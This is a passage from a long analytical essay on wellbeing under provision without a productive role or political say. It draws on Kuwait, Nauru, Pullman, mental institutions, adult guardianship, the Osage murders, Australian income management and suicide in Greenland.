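Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that a ruler who hands over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but one who hands over a small share can trigger it.

### Kuwait's jobs, schools and health

Kuwait is a difficult case for the simple version of rentier state theory. It is rich in oil and doesn't tax its citizens' incomes, but for most of the time from the early 1960s to 2024 it had an elected parliament with real powers. *Will Kuwait's Parliamentary Democracy Be Restored, Reformed, or Repudiated?* (Al Jasser and Brown, 2025) explains that parliament could shape laws, question ministers and vote on the choice of crown prince, although the emir appointed the government and could dissolve parliament. Political debate was freer than almost anywhere else in the region. Kuwaitis therefore had abundance and some collective say,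 but many lacked a productive role.

Bryn Barnard, who taught art in Kuwait for five years, describes the results of oil wealth there in ICWA's *Kuwait*, an essay that asks what life might be like if AI did all the work. The state guarantees citizens a job and gives them free education and health care, housing grants and subsidies. The emir occasionally forgives their debts or pays for a year of groceries. But many of the jobs exist mainly to pass on oil money, and employees face almost no risk of being fired. One investigation found an employee who had drawn a salary for more than a decade without going to work.

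The Rohingya refugees benefited from work they believed someone needed. A worker whose absence goes unnoticed for ten years would find it hard to believe that anyone needs their work. Kuwait's job guarantee may therefore provide an income and a title without much of the benefit to mental health.

Kuwait scores near the bottom in international tests of writing, science and mathematics, despite heavy spending on consultants and reform plans. In 2023, the authorities penalised four education ministry employees for selling exam questions and answers to at least 400 students. According to Barnard, hundreds of Kuwaitis who win scholarships to study abroad come home within a year, every year, because they can't do the work. Some of his pupils paid migrants to make their school projects. A guaranteed job probably weakens the incentive to study, but poor teaching could also explain the low scores.

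Kuwait is also among the most obese countries in the world and has the third-highest rate of type 2 diabetes. Barnard blames fast food, and he thinks polluted air and marriage between cousins cause other illnesses. None of these causes follows directly from having too little to do, though people with physical jobs would get more exercise.

These problems developed while Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf, so a lack of collective say is unlikely to be the main cause. The lack of a productive role is a better candidate, but Barnard's essay can't establish that. He taught at an international school, whose pupils may not have been typical. He also describes Kuwait as a democracy with frequent elections, although the emir had already suspended parliament.

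Other Kuwaitis have used their security to do ambitious work. Kuwait's film and television industry has earned it the name "The Hollywood of the Gulf", and its soap operas are especially popular during Ramadan. Sami Mohamed is known across the region for his political sculptures of bound and gagged figures. The painter and poet Shurooq Amin has shown her work in London and at the Venice Biennale, though the authorities regularly close her exhibitions in Kuwait. Fahed Al-Habib studied film in San Francisco on a state scholarship, gave up government support and worked his way up from editorial assistant to visual effects producer at Marvel Studios.

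These careers show that guaranteed provision doesn't always destroy ambition and that it pays for some people's training. But they can't show how common such success is, and Al-Habib advised one of Barnard's pupils to leave Kuwait.

### What changed when parliament closed

On 10 May 2024, Sheikh Meshal, who had become emir of Kuwait five months earlier, dissolved the newly elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Lawmaking passed to him and his government (International IDEA, *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution*, 2024). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), he also suspended the article that forbade the suspension.

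Many Kuwaitis were tired of parliament. The Arab Center Washington DC's *The Supremacy of Executive Power in Kuwait* reports that the country had held ten elections in 18 years and that only one parliament in that time had lasted a full term. When the emir dissolved parliament in 2024, he said he had to "rescue the country", according to Arab News' *Kuwait’s emir dissolves parliament, suspends some parts of constitution* (2024). The Arab Reform Initiative's *With Parliamentary Suspension, Kuwait Has More to Gain Than Lose* (2024) supported his decision, as its title suggests. Emirs had also suspended parliament in 1976 and 1986 and later restored it.

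But by March 2025, within a year of the suspension, the government had withdrawn citizenship from over 40,000 people, many of them women who had gained it legally through marriage. A court had ruled that judges could not review such decisions. Al Jasser and Brown argue that a resistant parliament would have made a campaign like this unthinkable. Most of Kuwait's benefits depend on citizenship, so people who lose it can lose those benefits too. Mill and Dahl had this kind of danger in mind, and it appeared even though the country was still rich.

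Parliament had also let people find out what the government was planning, because members could ask a minister about a rumour and the minister had to answer. After the suspension, more than 2,300 teachers applied for early retirement because of a rumour that the government would raise the retirement age and cut pensions. A spokesman eventually denied the rumour. The emir meets prominent families and the interior minister visits social gatherings, but Al Jasser and Brown think these meetings leave out many views and have done little to stop rumours.

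Parliament had still not returned by September 2026. In August, a decree took away naturalised citizens' right to vote or stand for parliament, according to the Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026). In September, Kuwait's highest appeal court sentenced several former members to between one and three years in prison. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) reports that their offences included spreading "false news" and challenging the emir's powers. Some of the cases arose from posts criticising compulsory fingerprint and face scans.

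It is too early to say how the suspension has affected Kuwaitis' wellbeing. Kuwait fell from 30th to 40th between the 2025 and 2026 happiness rankings, but sampling error could explain the drop, and both rankings include interviews from before May 2024. A useful test would compare how citizens' answers changed after the suspension with how they changed in nearby monarchies over the same period, and look separately at people who had gained citizenship by marriage.

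### Young citizens and migrant workers

The Gulf states are finding it harder to keep their side of the bargain, even without political upheaval. According to Hertog's *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf* (2023), young citizens in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia, which have less oil income per person than their neighbours, have lost the government job guarantee their parents had. The other Gulf states can still afford the guarantee but will probably face similar problems later.

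Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, argues that these young people now form a distinct social class. Older citizens keep their secure state jobs, while younger ones must compete in a private market where employers can hire migrants for much less. He thinks this divide helps explain political unrest in the region since the late 2000s. A 20-year-old Saudi working at McDonald's said of the change, "The weight is on our necks," in a New York Times article that Gengler and colleagues quote.

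Citizens can struggle to find work even when jobs are available. *Citizenship without belonging* describes how employers in Oman kept filling new posts with foreign recruits while young citizens campaigned for work. Emiratis are still better protected, but *Reforms or deforms* (2025) reports that they too are anxious about shrinking benefits and less secure jobs. Some even fear swapping places with foreigners.

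Where people can't vote, a government may find it easier to place the burden of reform on the young. But democracies also have labour markets where older workers keep secure jobs that younger ones can't get, so voting rights alone might not have prevented this outcome. The reforms may even help some young people if private jobs give them work that someone needs.

Citizens seem to care about how governments make cuts. Gengler and colleagues asked Qataris to choose between kinds of state spending. Respondents preferred public services open to everyone over larger private benefits that went mainly to well-connected people. This suggests that many would rather have modest provision they can count on than a chance at a ruler's favour.

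Migrants do much of the work that makes the citizens' way of life possible, but they have no part in the bargain. Barnard puts the ratio in Kuwait at three migrants to every citizen. They work as cooks, cleaners and builders, but also as teachers and managers. The anthropologist Anh Longva, quoted in Al-Bab (2014), argues that migrants' legal and social subjection to citizens helps keep Kuwait's political system in place, because even a citizen with little power is privileged compared with them. She also thinks this subjection helps keep Kuwaiti women out of productive work.

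Migrants have the productive role that many citizens lack, but it protects them only if they are hard to replace or have rights that don't depend on their employer. Palestinians did much of the work of building modern Kuwait, and about 400,000 eventually settled there. After some of them supported Iraq's invasion in 1990, the emir expelled the community and employers replaced them with other foreigners.

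### Norway and Nauru

Norway shows that a country can have oil wealth and keep its democracy. It found large amounts of oil in 1969, more than half a century after all its adult men and women had gained the vote. The state puts most of its oil revenue into an investment fund and spends only a small part of the fund's value each year. It also still taxes incomes, and most working-age Norwegians have jobs. They therefore keep their productive role and the bargaining power that, according to rentier state theory, oil takes away.

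Norway may have done well because it had strong institutions before it had oil, so no ruler could take the money for himself. It was also fairly rich, with capable officials and an educated population, so it isn't possible to tell from Norway alone how much of its success came from voting. Venezuela was also a democracy for decades while it lived on oil, but its democracy did not last.

Nauru, a small Pacific island, is the clearest evidence that self-government doesn't guarantee that people are well provided for. Australia, Britain and New Zealand controlled its phosphate, a mineral used in fertiliser, until independence in 1968. Nauru's government then took over, and income per person rose to the second highest in the world, after Saudi Arabia's. The Cove, the Australian Army's education site, reports that a trust fund meant to support people after the phosphate ran out peaked at over A$1.7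 billion, or roughly A$170,000 for each of the island's 10,000 or so residents.

Nauru lost nearly all of its phosphate wealth through corruption and bad investments. The government bought ships, aircraft and foreign hotels, and backed a failed London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. Politicians chartered planes to go shopping abroad. Nauruans could vote, but their leaders still wasted money that belonged to the next generation, which illustrates Dahl's claim that a vote does not guarantee good government.

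Nauruans are also in very poor health. More than two thirds of men and three quarters of women are obese, about a quarter of adults have diabetes, and life expectancy is only 67. Sudden wealth may not be the cause. The anthropologist Nancy Pollock, who worked on an official inquiry into the island's mined-out land, argues that ordinary Nauruans never had much of that wealth.

Pollock (2014), in *Nauru Phosphate History and the Resource Curse Narrative*, calls the wealth of Nauruans in the first half of the twentieth century a myth. In the 1920s, landowners received two pence for each ton of phosphate, about 0.2% of its sale price of more than £4. Mining also destroyed the coconut and pandanus trees that had fed Nauruans, who had to buy rice and tinned food from the company's store. They ended up living on a narrow strip of coast around a ruined interior.

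Pollock's evidence is strongest for the period before independence. It can't show that Nauruans stayed poor during the 1970s boom, though according to The Cove, most people did not live in luxury even then. Her account suggests that foreign rule started the change in diet and took away much of the land where people could have grown food. Nauru is therefore a poor example of what abundance does to people, and Nauruans' bad health is only partly evidence against self-rule.

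The comparison with Kuwait also suggests that politics was not the main cause. Kuwait had a ruling emir and Nauru had an elected government, but both now have very high rates of obesity and diabetes. People in both countries also moved quickly from physically demanding lives to dependence on imported food.

Nauruans have given up material advantages to keep control of their affairs. In 1963, Australia offered to resettle them on Curtis Island, off Queensland, with Australian citizenship and limited self-rule. They refused, and later won compensation for the damage to their land. Pollock reports that autonomy remained one of their most important principles throughout the century.

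Losing the money has since reduced that autonomy. Nauru began housing asylum seekers for Australia in 2001, and by 2021–22 the arrangement brought in about two thirds of the government's revenue. Under a treaty signed in December 2024, Australia promised A$140 million over five years and gained a veto over Nauru's security, banking and telecommunications dealings with other countries.

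## Company towns, closed institutions and legal guardianship

Gulf rulers decide how the state spends its money, but they mostly leave citizens to run their own homes. Some employers, hospitals and courts have controlled much more, including where particular people lived, what they could spend and whom they could see. Many of those people did badly, but the cause may have been dishonest or incompetent providers rather than the loss of choice. A better guardian could prevent theft and neglect, but not any harm that comes from having no choice.

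### Pullman, Illinois

In 1880 George Pullman's company, which made railway sleeping cars, bought land near Chicago and began building a town for its workers. The town's population grew from four in January 1881 to 8,203 in September 1884. The economist Richard Ely spent ten days there and admired much of what he saw (*Pullman*, 1885). Even the cheapest flats had water and gas, and the town had a theatre and a library of 6,000 books. About 7 in every 1,000 residents died each year, compared with about 15 in the rest of the township. Good sewers probably helped, but a new factory town also attracts people of working age, who are less likely to die.

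The company owned every building, including the church, and could end any lease at ten days' notice without giving a reason. It ran everything except the school, and officers of the company or related firms held nearly all the school board seats. When some of the men tried to set up their own accident insurance, the company discouraged it. Ely wrote of the typical resident that "everything is done for him, nothing by him". The town had no newspaper, and Ely could not find one resident willing to criticise the place in print under their own name. He gathered opinions in other ways, such as taking his wife's boots to different shoemakers and chatting with them.

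Most of the skilled workers Ely met were fairly satisfied with their pay, and some people who left in frustration came back because they missed the comforts. But few people settled, and one woman who had lived there for two years knew only three families who had been there when she arrived. Ely predicted that even well-meaning employers would abuse this much power "in the hour of temptation and pressure".

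The United States Strike Commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company* reports that until June 1893 wages were good and nobody complained about the rents. Even the company's refusal to let workers buy land and build homes caused no trouble. Then, in the depression of 1893, the company cut wages by about 25% without lowering rents. At the prices Ely had recorded, a mechanic earning $2.50 a day for 26 days a month would have spent 26% of his pay on a $17-a-month cottage before such a cut and 35% after it. In the year to July 1894, the company's wage bill fell by 38% while its dividends rose by 14%.

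It is less clear whether the rents were unfair. Ely thought they were about three-fifths of Chicago's, but the United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike* puts them 20–25% above Chicago's for similar accommodation. The estimates are nine years apart, and the commission's leaves out the value of the town's beauty and sanitation. The commission thought the beauty was worth little money to workers, especially when they were short of bread. Pullman said in *Testimony before the U.S. Strike Commission* that he had set the rents to earn a 6% return, and that more than 1,100 employees owned homes or lived outside the town. The commission thought other employees stayed in the town because they expected the company to favour its tenants when work was scarce.

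Pullman workers went on strike in May 1894, and the company said there was nothing to arbitrate. *The Strike of 1894*, from the National Park Service, describes how a railway union then refused to handle Pullman cars, which crippled rail traffic across the country. The federal government sent in troops, dozens of people died, and the strikers lost. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to sell the housing, and residents eventually got the first chance to buy it.

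Pullman fits the theory that having a say protects people. Lacking one did little visible harm while business was good, but it left workers with no way to negotiate once business was bad. In the *Report on the Chicago Strike*, reproduced by Teaching American History, the commission recommended that employers recognise unions and consult their workers. But a say would not have ended the depression, and workers elsewhere also took wage cuts. The fear Ely noticed is better evidence that the company's power did some harm in itself, because he found it in a prosperous year when the company was treating most people fairly well.

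### Life inside a total institution

In *Asylums* (1961), the sociologist Erving Goffman studied places such as mental hospitals and prisons, which people, unlike Pullman's workers, mostly could not leave. He called them total institutions. People in them sleep, work and spend their free time in one place, under one authority and on a fixed schedule, alongside many others who receive the same treatment. Goffman spent a year observing patients at St Elizabeths, a Washington hospital that had more than 7,000 patients.

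In *Asylums* (1961), Erving Goffman argued that admission to a mental hospital strips people of the things they use to maintain their sense of who they are, such as their own clothes, a private space and control over when they eat or wash. Staff might then treat a patient's protest as a symptom of the illness and impose more restrictions, which would give the patient more to protest about.

Other patients became what Goffman called colonised. They built a fairly contented life out of what the hospital offered and might even try to avoid discharge. This looks like an adaptive preference, and it makes satisfaction inside an institution hard to interpret. But Goffman had no comparison group, and he acknowledged that he may have been distressed on patients' behalf by conditions that bothered some of them less. Studies that follow the same people before and after they leave are more informative.

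### What happened to people who left

In 1977 a federal judge ruled that Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities, could not give its residents constitutionally adequate care. He ordered the authorities to serve them in the community instead. *The Pennhurst Longitudinal Study* (Conroy and Bradley, 1985) followed the 1,154 residents, who had lived there for an average of 24 years. In London, *The TAPS Project* (Leff, Trieman and colleagues, 2000) followed psychiatric patients who had spent at least a year in one of two hospitals due to close.

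| | Pennhurst | London |
|---|---|---|
| Main group followed after leaving | 176 people | 670 people |
| Typical new home | 3 residents, with staff | 8 residents, with staff |
| Everyday skills | Large gain, then slower progress | Gain in the first year, partly lost later |
| Illness or general health | No change in health | No change in psychiatric symptoms |
| Wanted to stay in the new home | 63% of the 30 interviewed | 84% |

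People who left Pennhurst gained about ten times as much in everyday skills as similar people who stayed. The interviews are better evidence about choice. In 1980 the researchers interviewed 56 residents who could answer questions, and used check questions to set aside inconsistent replies. Of these residents, 39% wanted to stay at Pennhurst and 23% wanted to live somewhere else. Among the 30 who later moved, 12 had said they were happy at Pennhurst, and 22 said they were happy in their new homes. The 26 still waiting to move were no happier than before.

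Many families changed their minds too. Before the moves, 72% said they were unlikely to agree to one, and fewer than 20% strongly favoured moving. Afterwards, more than 60% strongly favoured it, although many still worried that the new homes might not last.

Pennhurst comes close to the test for adaptive preferences that Elster's account suggests, and the results imply that much of the residents' contentment depended on not having known anything else. They had also rarely had to form an opinion. Both those who moved and those who stayed gave more consistent answers in the second interview, and Conroy and Bradley suspect that the first had started them thinking about what they wanted. A guardian who had surveyed them once and acted on the result would have kept many of them in a place they liked less.

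The move changed more than how much choice people had. Those who left received 225 hours of services a month, compared with 189 for those who stayed, and they lived in ordinary houses. Some of their gains must have come from better care. After allowing for differences in ability, people may even have learned more in the more regimented of the new homes, though the researchers called this finding tentative.

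The London study comes closer to separating choice from care. Hospital wards had an average of 26 rules, while the new homes had 10, and patients greatly appreciated the extra freedom. Their symptoms did not improve, so reduced illness does not explain their greater satisfaction, though better surroundings may also have contributed to it. Most still had few friends, and 38% went back into hospital at some point over five years.

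Only about four of the 670 London patients became homeless after leaving hospital, despite critics' fears that closures would put patients on the street. Leaving did not raise the rate of death or suicide. *Team for the Assessment of Psychiatric Services (TAPS) Project 33* reports that 24 of 737 discharged patients died before the one-year follow-up, two of them by suicide. The main failure was a shortage of beds in the wards for new emergencies, partly because planners had not allowed for former patients who would need to come back.

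Other closures have had broadly similar results. *The Effectiveness of Mental Health Rehabilitation Services*, a 2021 review, covers 18 studies from seven countries and found closure successful overall, but only one study assigned patients at random and most were of low quality. *A Systematic Review of Outcomes for People With Intellectual Disabilities* (Rubenstein, Glasby and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 British studies of people with intellectual disabilities or autism. Their lives generally improved after they left hospital, but the gains often levelled off after a few years, and a minority preferred the hospital.

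The review also found that studies tended to report larger gains in quality of life when staff or relatives did the rating than when residents rated their own. Three studies that made a serious effort to ask residents found no change. Carers may notice the new kitchen and garden, while residents are more aware that someone else still decides when they go out. Many people remained under close control after moving, so these studies may understate the benefits of real independence.

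### The closure that killed people

Leaving an institution can also be deadly. In 2015 officials in the South African province of Gauteng ended a contract with Life Esidimeni, a private company that had cared for psychiatric patients since 1970. They said they wanted to save money and follow international advice on moving patients into the community. *Licensing and regulation of the mental health residential care facilities* reports that the company's hospitals discharged 1,442 people within six months and that 144 died, about one in ten.

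The inquest counted 141 deaths. According to Judge Teffo (2024), in *Life Esidimeni Inquest*, officials sent patients to charities without properly checking that the charities were ready. Some had no premises when the planning began. One had expected to look after children but received adults, and 18 of them died. The province paid the charities three or four months late, so staff resigned. Mental health experts had warned against the plan, and one group went to court and won a promise that officials would consult it before discharging more patients, but the officials carried on without doing so.

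Teffo found that two officials had negligently caused nine of the deaths. In April 2026 prosecutors announced that they would bring charges over the affair.

London closed its hospitals without any rise in deaths, so incompetence is the obvious cause of the harm here. But the patients and their families also had no power to stop the bad decisions. The patients had as little say in leaving as they had once had in staying, and officials sent some of them home over the objections of relatives who said they could not cope. If patients or their families had been able to refuse a transfer, many of those who died would probably have survived.

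### Adult guardianship

A court can take away most of a person's choices without sending them to an institution. Typically, a relative or a hospital asks a judge to find that an adult cannot manage their own affairs because of dementia, an intellectual disability or a mental illness. If the judge agrees, the court appoints a guardian, who may be a relative, a professional or a public official. A limited guardian decides only certain matters, such as medical treatment. A full guardian can decide where the person lives, how their money is spent and sometimes whom they see. To end the guardianship, the person usually has to go back to court, often without control of the money that would pay for a lawyer.

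Most American states do not keep reliable counts, but a common estimate is that about 1.3 million adults have guardians, who control some $50 billion of their assets. The best-known recent case is the singer Britney Spears, who was under a Californian form of guardianship from 2008 to 2021. She released albums and performed for years in Las Vegas while her father and others controlled her money and much of her daily life. She had wealth and demanding work but very little personal choice. In 2021 she told a judge that the arrangement was abusive and had made her deeply unhappy, while her father maintained that it had protected her. One disputed case can't settle much, but it does show that money and important work do not always make up for a loss of choice.

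Nobody knows how often guardians steal. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians over two decades. In 20 cases it examined closely, guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people. It chose those cases because something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence about guardians in general. Relatives and strangers also steal from people with dementia who have no guardian, and an honest guardian can prevent such theft.

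There is little evidence on whether guardianship makes people better or worse off. In the most relevant experiment, in Cleveland in the 1960s, Margaret Blenkner and her colleagues randomly assigned about 160 frail older people to either intensive protective services, which could include guardianship, or the ordinary help available. More people in the intensive group entered institutions, and more of them died. Later researchers argued that this group had been older and frailer from the start, which can easily happen by chance in a small trial. The trial also tested the services as a package, so guardianship may have had little to do with the results.

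More recent American surveys find that adults with intellectual disabilities who have guardians make fewer of their own choices and are less likely to have paid jobs than those without guardians. But courts are more likely to appoint guardians for people who need more help, so these differences would appear even if guardianship did no harm. To measure the effect of guardianship, researchers could compare similar people whose cases went to judges who appoint guardians more or less often.

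### Help with deciding

International law has moved against guardianship ahead of this evidence. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to give them access to the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that governments should replace systems in which someone else decides for disabled people with systems that support them in making their own decisions. The committee added that if nobody can establish what a person wants, decisions should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences, not someone else's view of their best interests.

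Some governments disagree, including Australia and Canada, which ratified the convention but declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. Someone in a coma cannot decide anything, however much support they receive, and guessing what they would have wanted may differ little in practice from what a conscientious guardian already does. The two standards lead to different decisions when a person clearly wants something that looks bad for them, such as staying alone in a house where they keep falling.

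Under supported decision-making, a disabled person chooses one or more helpers to explain the options and help communicate the choice, but still makes the decision. The evidence so far comes mostly from small pilots, including one in South Australia with 26 people from 2010 to 2012 and one in Massachusetts with nine. Many participants became more confident and made more decisions, and the Massachusetts evaluators found no sign that helpers had abused their position.

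Neither pilot had a control group, and both relied on volunteers. People with a trusted friend or relative willing to help are also the most likely to do well under any system. In a 2013 review, the legal scholar Nina Kohn and her colleagues pointed out that researchers knew very little about what happens between helper and helped. A forceful helper could in effect make the decisions, with less supervision than a court gives a guardian. The pilots make it plausible that many people under guardianship could manage with help, but it would take a randomised trial to show how much better their lives would be.

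### The Osage guardianships

The Osage of Oklahoma lost control of their money mainly because of their ancestry, whereas most people with guardians today need some help. When the US government divided the Osage reservation into individual plots in 1906, Osage leaders insisted on keeping the oil and minerals beneath it as common property. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received an equal share of the income. In 1923 the payments came to more than $30 million, or about $13,500 a share, which made the Osage among the richest people in the world per person.

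The federal government issued certificates of competency to Osage people whom it considered able to manage their own affairs. In practice, local courts almost always appointed guardians for people with only Osage ancestors, however capable they were, and usually chose prominent white citizens. From 1921, adults without a certificate could draw no more than $1,000 of their own income each quarter. That was still enough to live comfortably, so a survey of living standards would have shown few problems.

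Many guardians treated the role as a business. A guardian who owned a shop could buy goods from it for his ward at several times the normal price. In *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), the journalist David Grann cites a government estimate that guardians stole at least $8 million directly from Osage accounts before 1925.

Because shares in the oil passed to heirs, some people stood to gain from an Osage person's death. The rancher William Hale organised the killing of several relatives of Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman married to his nephew, Ernest. Their shares were passing to Mollie, which put them within reach of Ernest, who was her guardian and took part in the plot. Investigators at the time counted about two dozen suspicious deaths, and Grann thinks there were far more. In 1925 Congress barred people without Indian ancestry from inheriting shares from anyone who was at least half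 Osage.

This harm came overwhelmingly from bad faith. Abundance contributed only by attracting thieves, and there is little sign that the spending limit alone would have hurt the Osage much. But losing control of their money made the theft far easier, because a person who suspected their guardian could dismiss him only with the help of a court, which had often appointed him as a favour. The Osage case also shows that a competence test can go badly wrong when the people who apply it profit from finding others incompetent.

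The guardianships took personal choice away from individuals, but the Osage still had some collective say, and it helped them. Their leaders had secured the oil in 1906, and their tribal council asked the federal government to investigate the murders.

### Money that nobody could account for

Large losses can occur without theft. From 1887 the US government held in trust much of the land it had allotted to individual Native Americans. It leased the land to ranchers, loggers and oil companies, and was supposed to pay the income to the owners through individual accounts. Elouise Cobell, a banker and treasurer of the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, spent years trying to find out how much the government owed people. In 1996 she sued on behalf of several hundred thousand account holders.

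A federal court ruled in 1999 that the government had failed in its duty as trustee. The government had lost or destroyed so many records that nobody could work out what was missing. Cobell's side claimed tens of billions of dollars. A judge put the figure at $455.6 million in 2008, but a higher court overturned his ruling. The sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion, with about $1.5 billion for account holders and most of the rest for buying back land that inheritance had split among so many owners that they could hardly use it.

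The range of these estimates reflects how poor the accounting was. Incompetence and neglect explain most of the failure, but the government also had little reason to fix it because it didn't have to answer to the account holders. They could not simply choose another trustee, the way someone who distrusts a private bank can move their money. The Eastern Band of Cherokee, by contrast, control their own casino income. Nobody measured how the missing money affected the wellbeing of Cobell's fellow account holders, many of whom were very poor.

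### Income management in Australia

In 2007 the Australian government restricted what many Aboriginal people could spend their benefits on, without officially reducing the amount. The restriction was part of an emergency intervention in the Northern Territory that followed a report on child abuse. Schurer (2018) quotes the minister responsible, Mal Brough, who wanted to stop cash being spent on substance abuse and gambling and to ensure that money meant for children reached them. Everyone on benefits in the affected communities, including people who had always managed their money well, had to spend at least half of their benefits on essentials such as food and housing.

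The policy reached different communities at different times, which allowed Doyle, Schurer and Silburn (2022), in *Unintended consequences of welfare reform*, to estimate its effect on babies who were in the womb when it arrived. The 2020 version of the paper, by Doyle and colleagues, estimates that average birthweight fell by 95 grams, about 3%, and that the share of babies with low birthweight rose by 3 percentage points. Birthweight should have risen if the policy had improved mothers' diets and cut their drinking and smoking.

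The damage may have lasted. *Income and immunity* (Doyle and Schurer, 2023) links early exposure to the policy with later hospital admissions, mostly for infections. Birthweight accounted for only a small part of this effect. The government also brought in alcohol bans and extra police at the same time, so the estimates hold only if those measures did not reach communities on the same timetable as the policy.

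Doyle and Schurer think that families suddenly had less money they could spend, so pregnant women and babies ate less well. Benefits had not officially fallen, so people probably had trouble getting at the managed half of their money. If so, poor administration caused the harm, and a system that worked from the first day might have avoided it.

Losing control may also have done harm more directly. A preliminary analysis of another survey found that mothers who moved onto income management reported more demands for money from relatives and more family arguments that upset their children. According to the broadcaster SBS, Silburn said researchers still needed to establish whether the cause was the policy itself, its administration or resentment at being compelled.

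Rob Bray and colleagues published the official evaluation in 2014. They studied a revised scheme that had replaced the original in 2010 and no longer applied only to Aboriginal communities, and they found no good evidence that it had changed what people bought or improved their children's lives. Much as Mill expected of people under a benevolent despot, many also seemed to become more dependent on the welfare system, because the scheme managed their money for them and they had less need to learn to do it themselves.

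Some people liked the scheme, however, and said it helped them keep money back from relatives who pressed them for it. Those who had volunteered tended to be more positive than those who had no choice, which suggests that the government could have offered the same help only to people who wanted it. The difference doesn't prove that compulsion did the damage, because volunteers presumably expected to benefit.

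## Indigenous peoples under colonial and federal administration

Most colonial governments took far more from indigenous peoples than they gave. They seized land, spread epidemics and suppressed languages, so the damage they did is poor evidence about life under a guardian who provides well. Better evidence comes from places like Greenland, where health, housing or income improved while outsiders made the main decisions. It also comes from communities that later took back some control while outside money kept coming, including some Canadian First Nations and American tribes, though few of their members have ever been as rich as the Osage were under their guardians.

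### Danish modernisation in Greenland

Greenland was a Danish colony until 1953. Bjerregaard and Larsen (2016), in *Health Aspects of Colonization and the Post-Colonial Period in Greenland*, call the colonisation "relatively benign", because settlers did not take over the land, nobody enslaved the Greenlanders and their language survived. But in the eighteenth century nearly every winter brought periods of severe hunger, and tuberculosis and other infections still killed many people in the first half of the twentieth.

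After the Second World War, a Danish commission recommended developing commercial fishing in Greenland and moving more of its scattered population into towns. After Greenland became part of Denmark in 1953, the state built hospitals in every town and improved housing. Deaths from tuberculosis and acute infections fell steeply until the 1960s and are now negligible. The population grew from 24,000 to 56,000.

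Greenlanders were safer and better housed than their grandparents had been, but Danes largely planned and staffed the new society, making most of the big decisions and holding many of the skilled jobs. Their share of the population rose from 4% in 1950 to 19% in 1975. Greenlanders who spoke no Danish were at a disadvantage in schools and offices. The share of people living in villages fell from half to 15% by 2014. In 2013, people born in Greenland still earned on average only 55% as much as residents born elsewhere.

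Suicide had been very rare. Bjerregaard and Larsen (2015), in *Time trend by region of suicides and suicidal thoughts among Greenland Inuit*, give an annual rate of 2.4 per 100,000 people for 1901–1930 and found only one recorded suicide between 1951 and 1959. Those records were less thorough than modern ones, but missed cases could hardly explain the later rise. The table shows figures from Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues (2023), in *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit*. The figures in the last column are adjusted for changes in the age of the population.

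| Period | Suicides per 100,000 people a year | Adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 28.7 | 33.3 |
| 1975–1979 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| 1980–1984 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| 1985–1989 | 120.5 | 99.7 |
| 1995–1999 | 102.4 | 106.1 |
| 2005–2009 | 83.7 | 84.6 |
| 2015–2018 | 81.3 | 80.4 |

The unadjusted rate peaked in the late 1980s, but the adjusted rate peaked in the late 1990s. Greenland probably had unusually many young adults, the group most at risk, in the 1980s. In recent years the rate has been about seven times Denmark's.

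### Why suicide rose around home rule

Greenlanders voted for home rule in 1979 and for wider self-government in 2008. Their suicide rate more than doubled between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, the steepest rise on record, and forty years after home rule it was still well above its level in the years just before. If a collective say protected people from despair, the rate should have fallen after 1979, or at least risen more slowly.

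Home rule is unlikely to have caused the rise in suicide. The rate had been increasing since about 1960, and it peaked at different times in different regions, even though home rule reached the whole country at once. In the capital, Nuuk, the rate passed 150 in the 1980s and fell to around 60 from the 2000s. In East Greenland, which modernised later and is still poorer, it reached about 300 in the late 1990s. This pattern fits the order in which the regions modernised much better than it fits the date of home rule.

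The ages of those who died also point to an earlier cause. Youth suicide began to rise among people born in the 1950s and more than quadrupled among those born in the following decade. Someone aged 20 to 24 in the early 1980s was born between 1955 and 1964 and grew up while Danish planners were rebuilding the country. The harm may have taken twenty years to appear. If so, planners in the 1960s could reasonably have concluded from falling death rates that all was well.

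Alcohol contributed to suicide in Greenland, but suicide did not closely follow changes in drinking. General sale of alcohol became legal in 1955, and by 1960 Greenlanders drank more per person than Danes. Consumption kept rising until 1987, except between 1979 and 1982, when the authorities restricted sales. Suicide rose fastest around the time of the restrictions, and it stayed high after drinking fell sharply in the late 1980s.

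A delayed effect through childhood would fit these dates better. In a 2014 survey, 29% of Greenlanders born in the late 1970s said there had often been alcohol problems in their childhood home, compared with 12% of those born in 1950. Among men who had grown up with frequent alcohol problems, 18% had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with 8% of those who had grown up with none. Childhood sexual abuse was even more strongly linked to suicidal thoughts, and was more common in homes with alcohol problems. Young people born in the 1990s, more than a decade after home rule began, have had lower suicide rates than those born between 1960 and 1989. Self-government may have slowly helped them, or their parents may simply have drunk less.

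The most plausible reading is that very rapid change damaged a generation, which then passed some of the damage to its children. It is much less clear that Danish control was to blame. A Greenlandic government might have chosen a slower pace, but it might also have wanted hospitals and warm houses as quickly as possible. Bjerregaard and Larsen acknowledge that the causal link between colonial stress and the conditions of the 1960s and 1970s is only an inference.

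Greenland is also a weak test of self-government because home rule was limited at first. Denmark handed over public services one at a time, and its subsidies were still worth about a quarter of the island's economy in 2013. It kept control of health care until 1992, and doctors in that health service had fitted thousands of Greenlandic women and girls with contraceptive coils, many without their consent.

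### Contraception without consent

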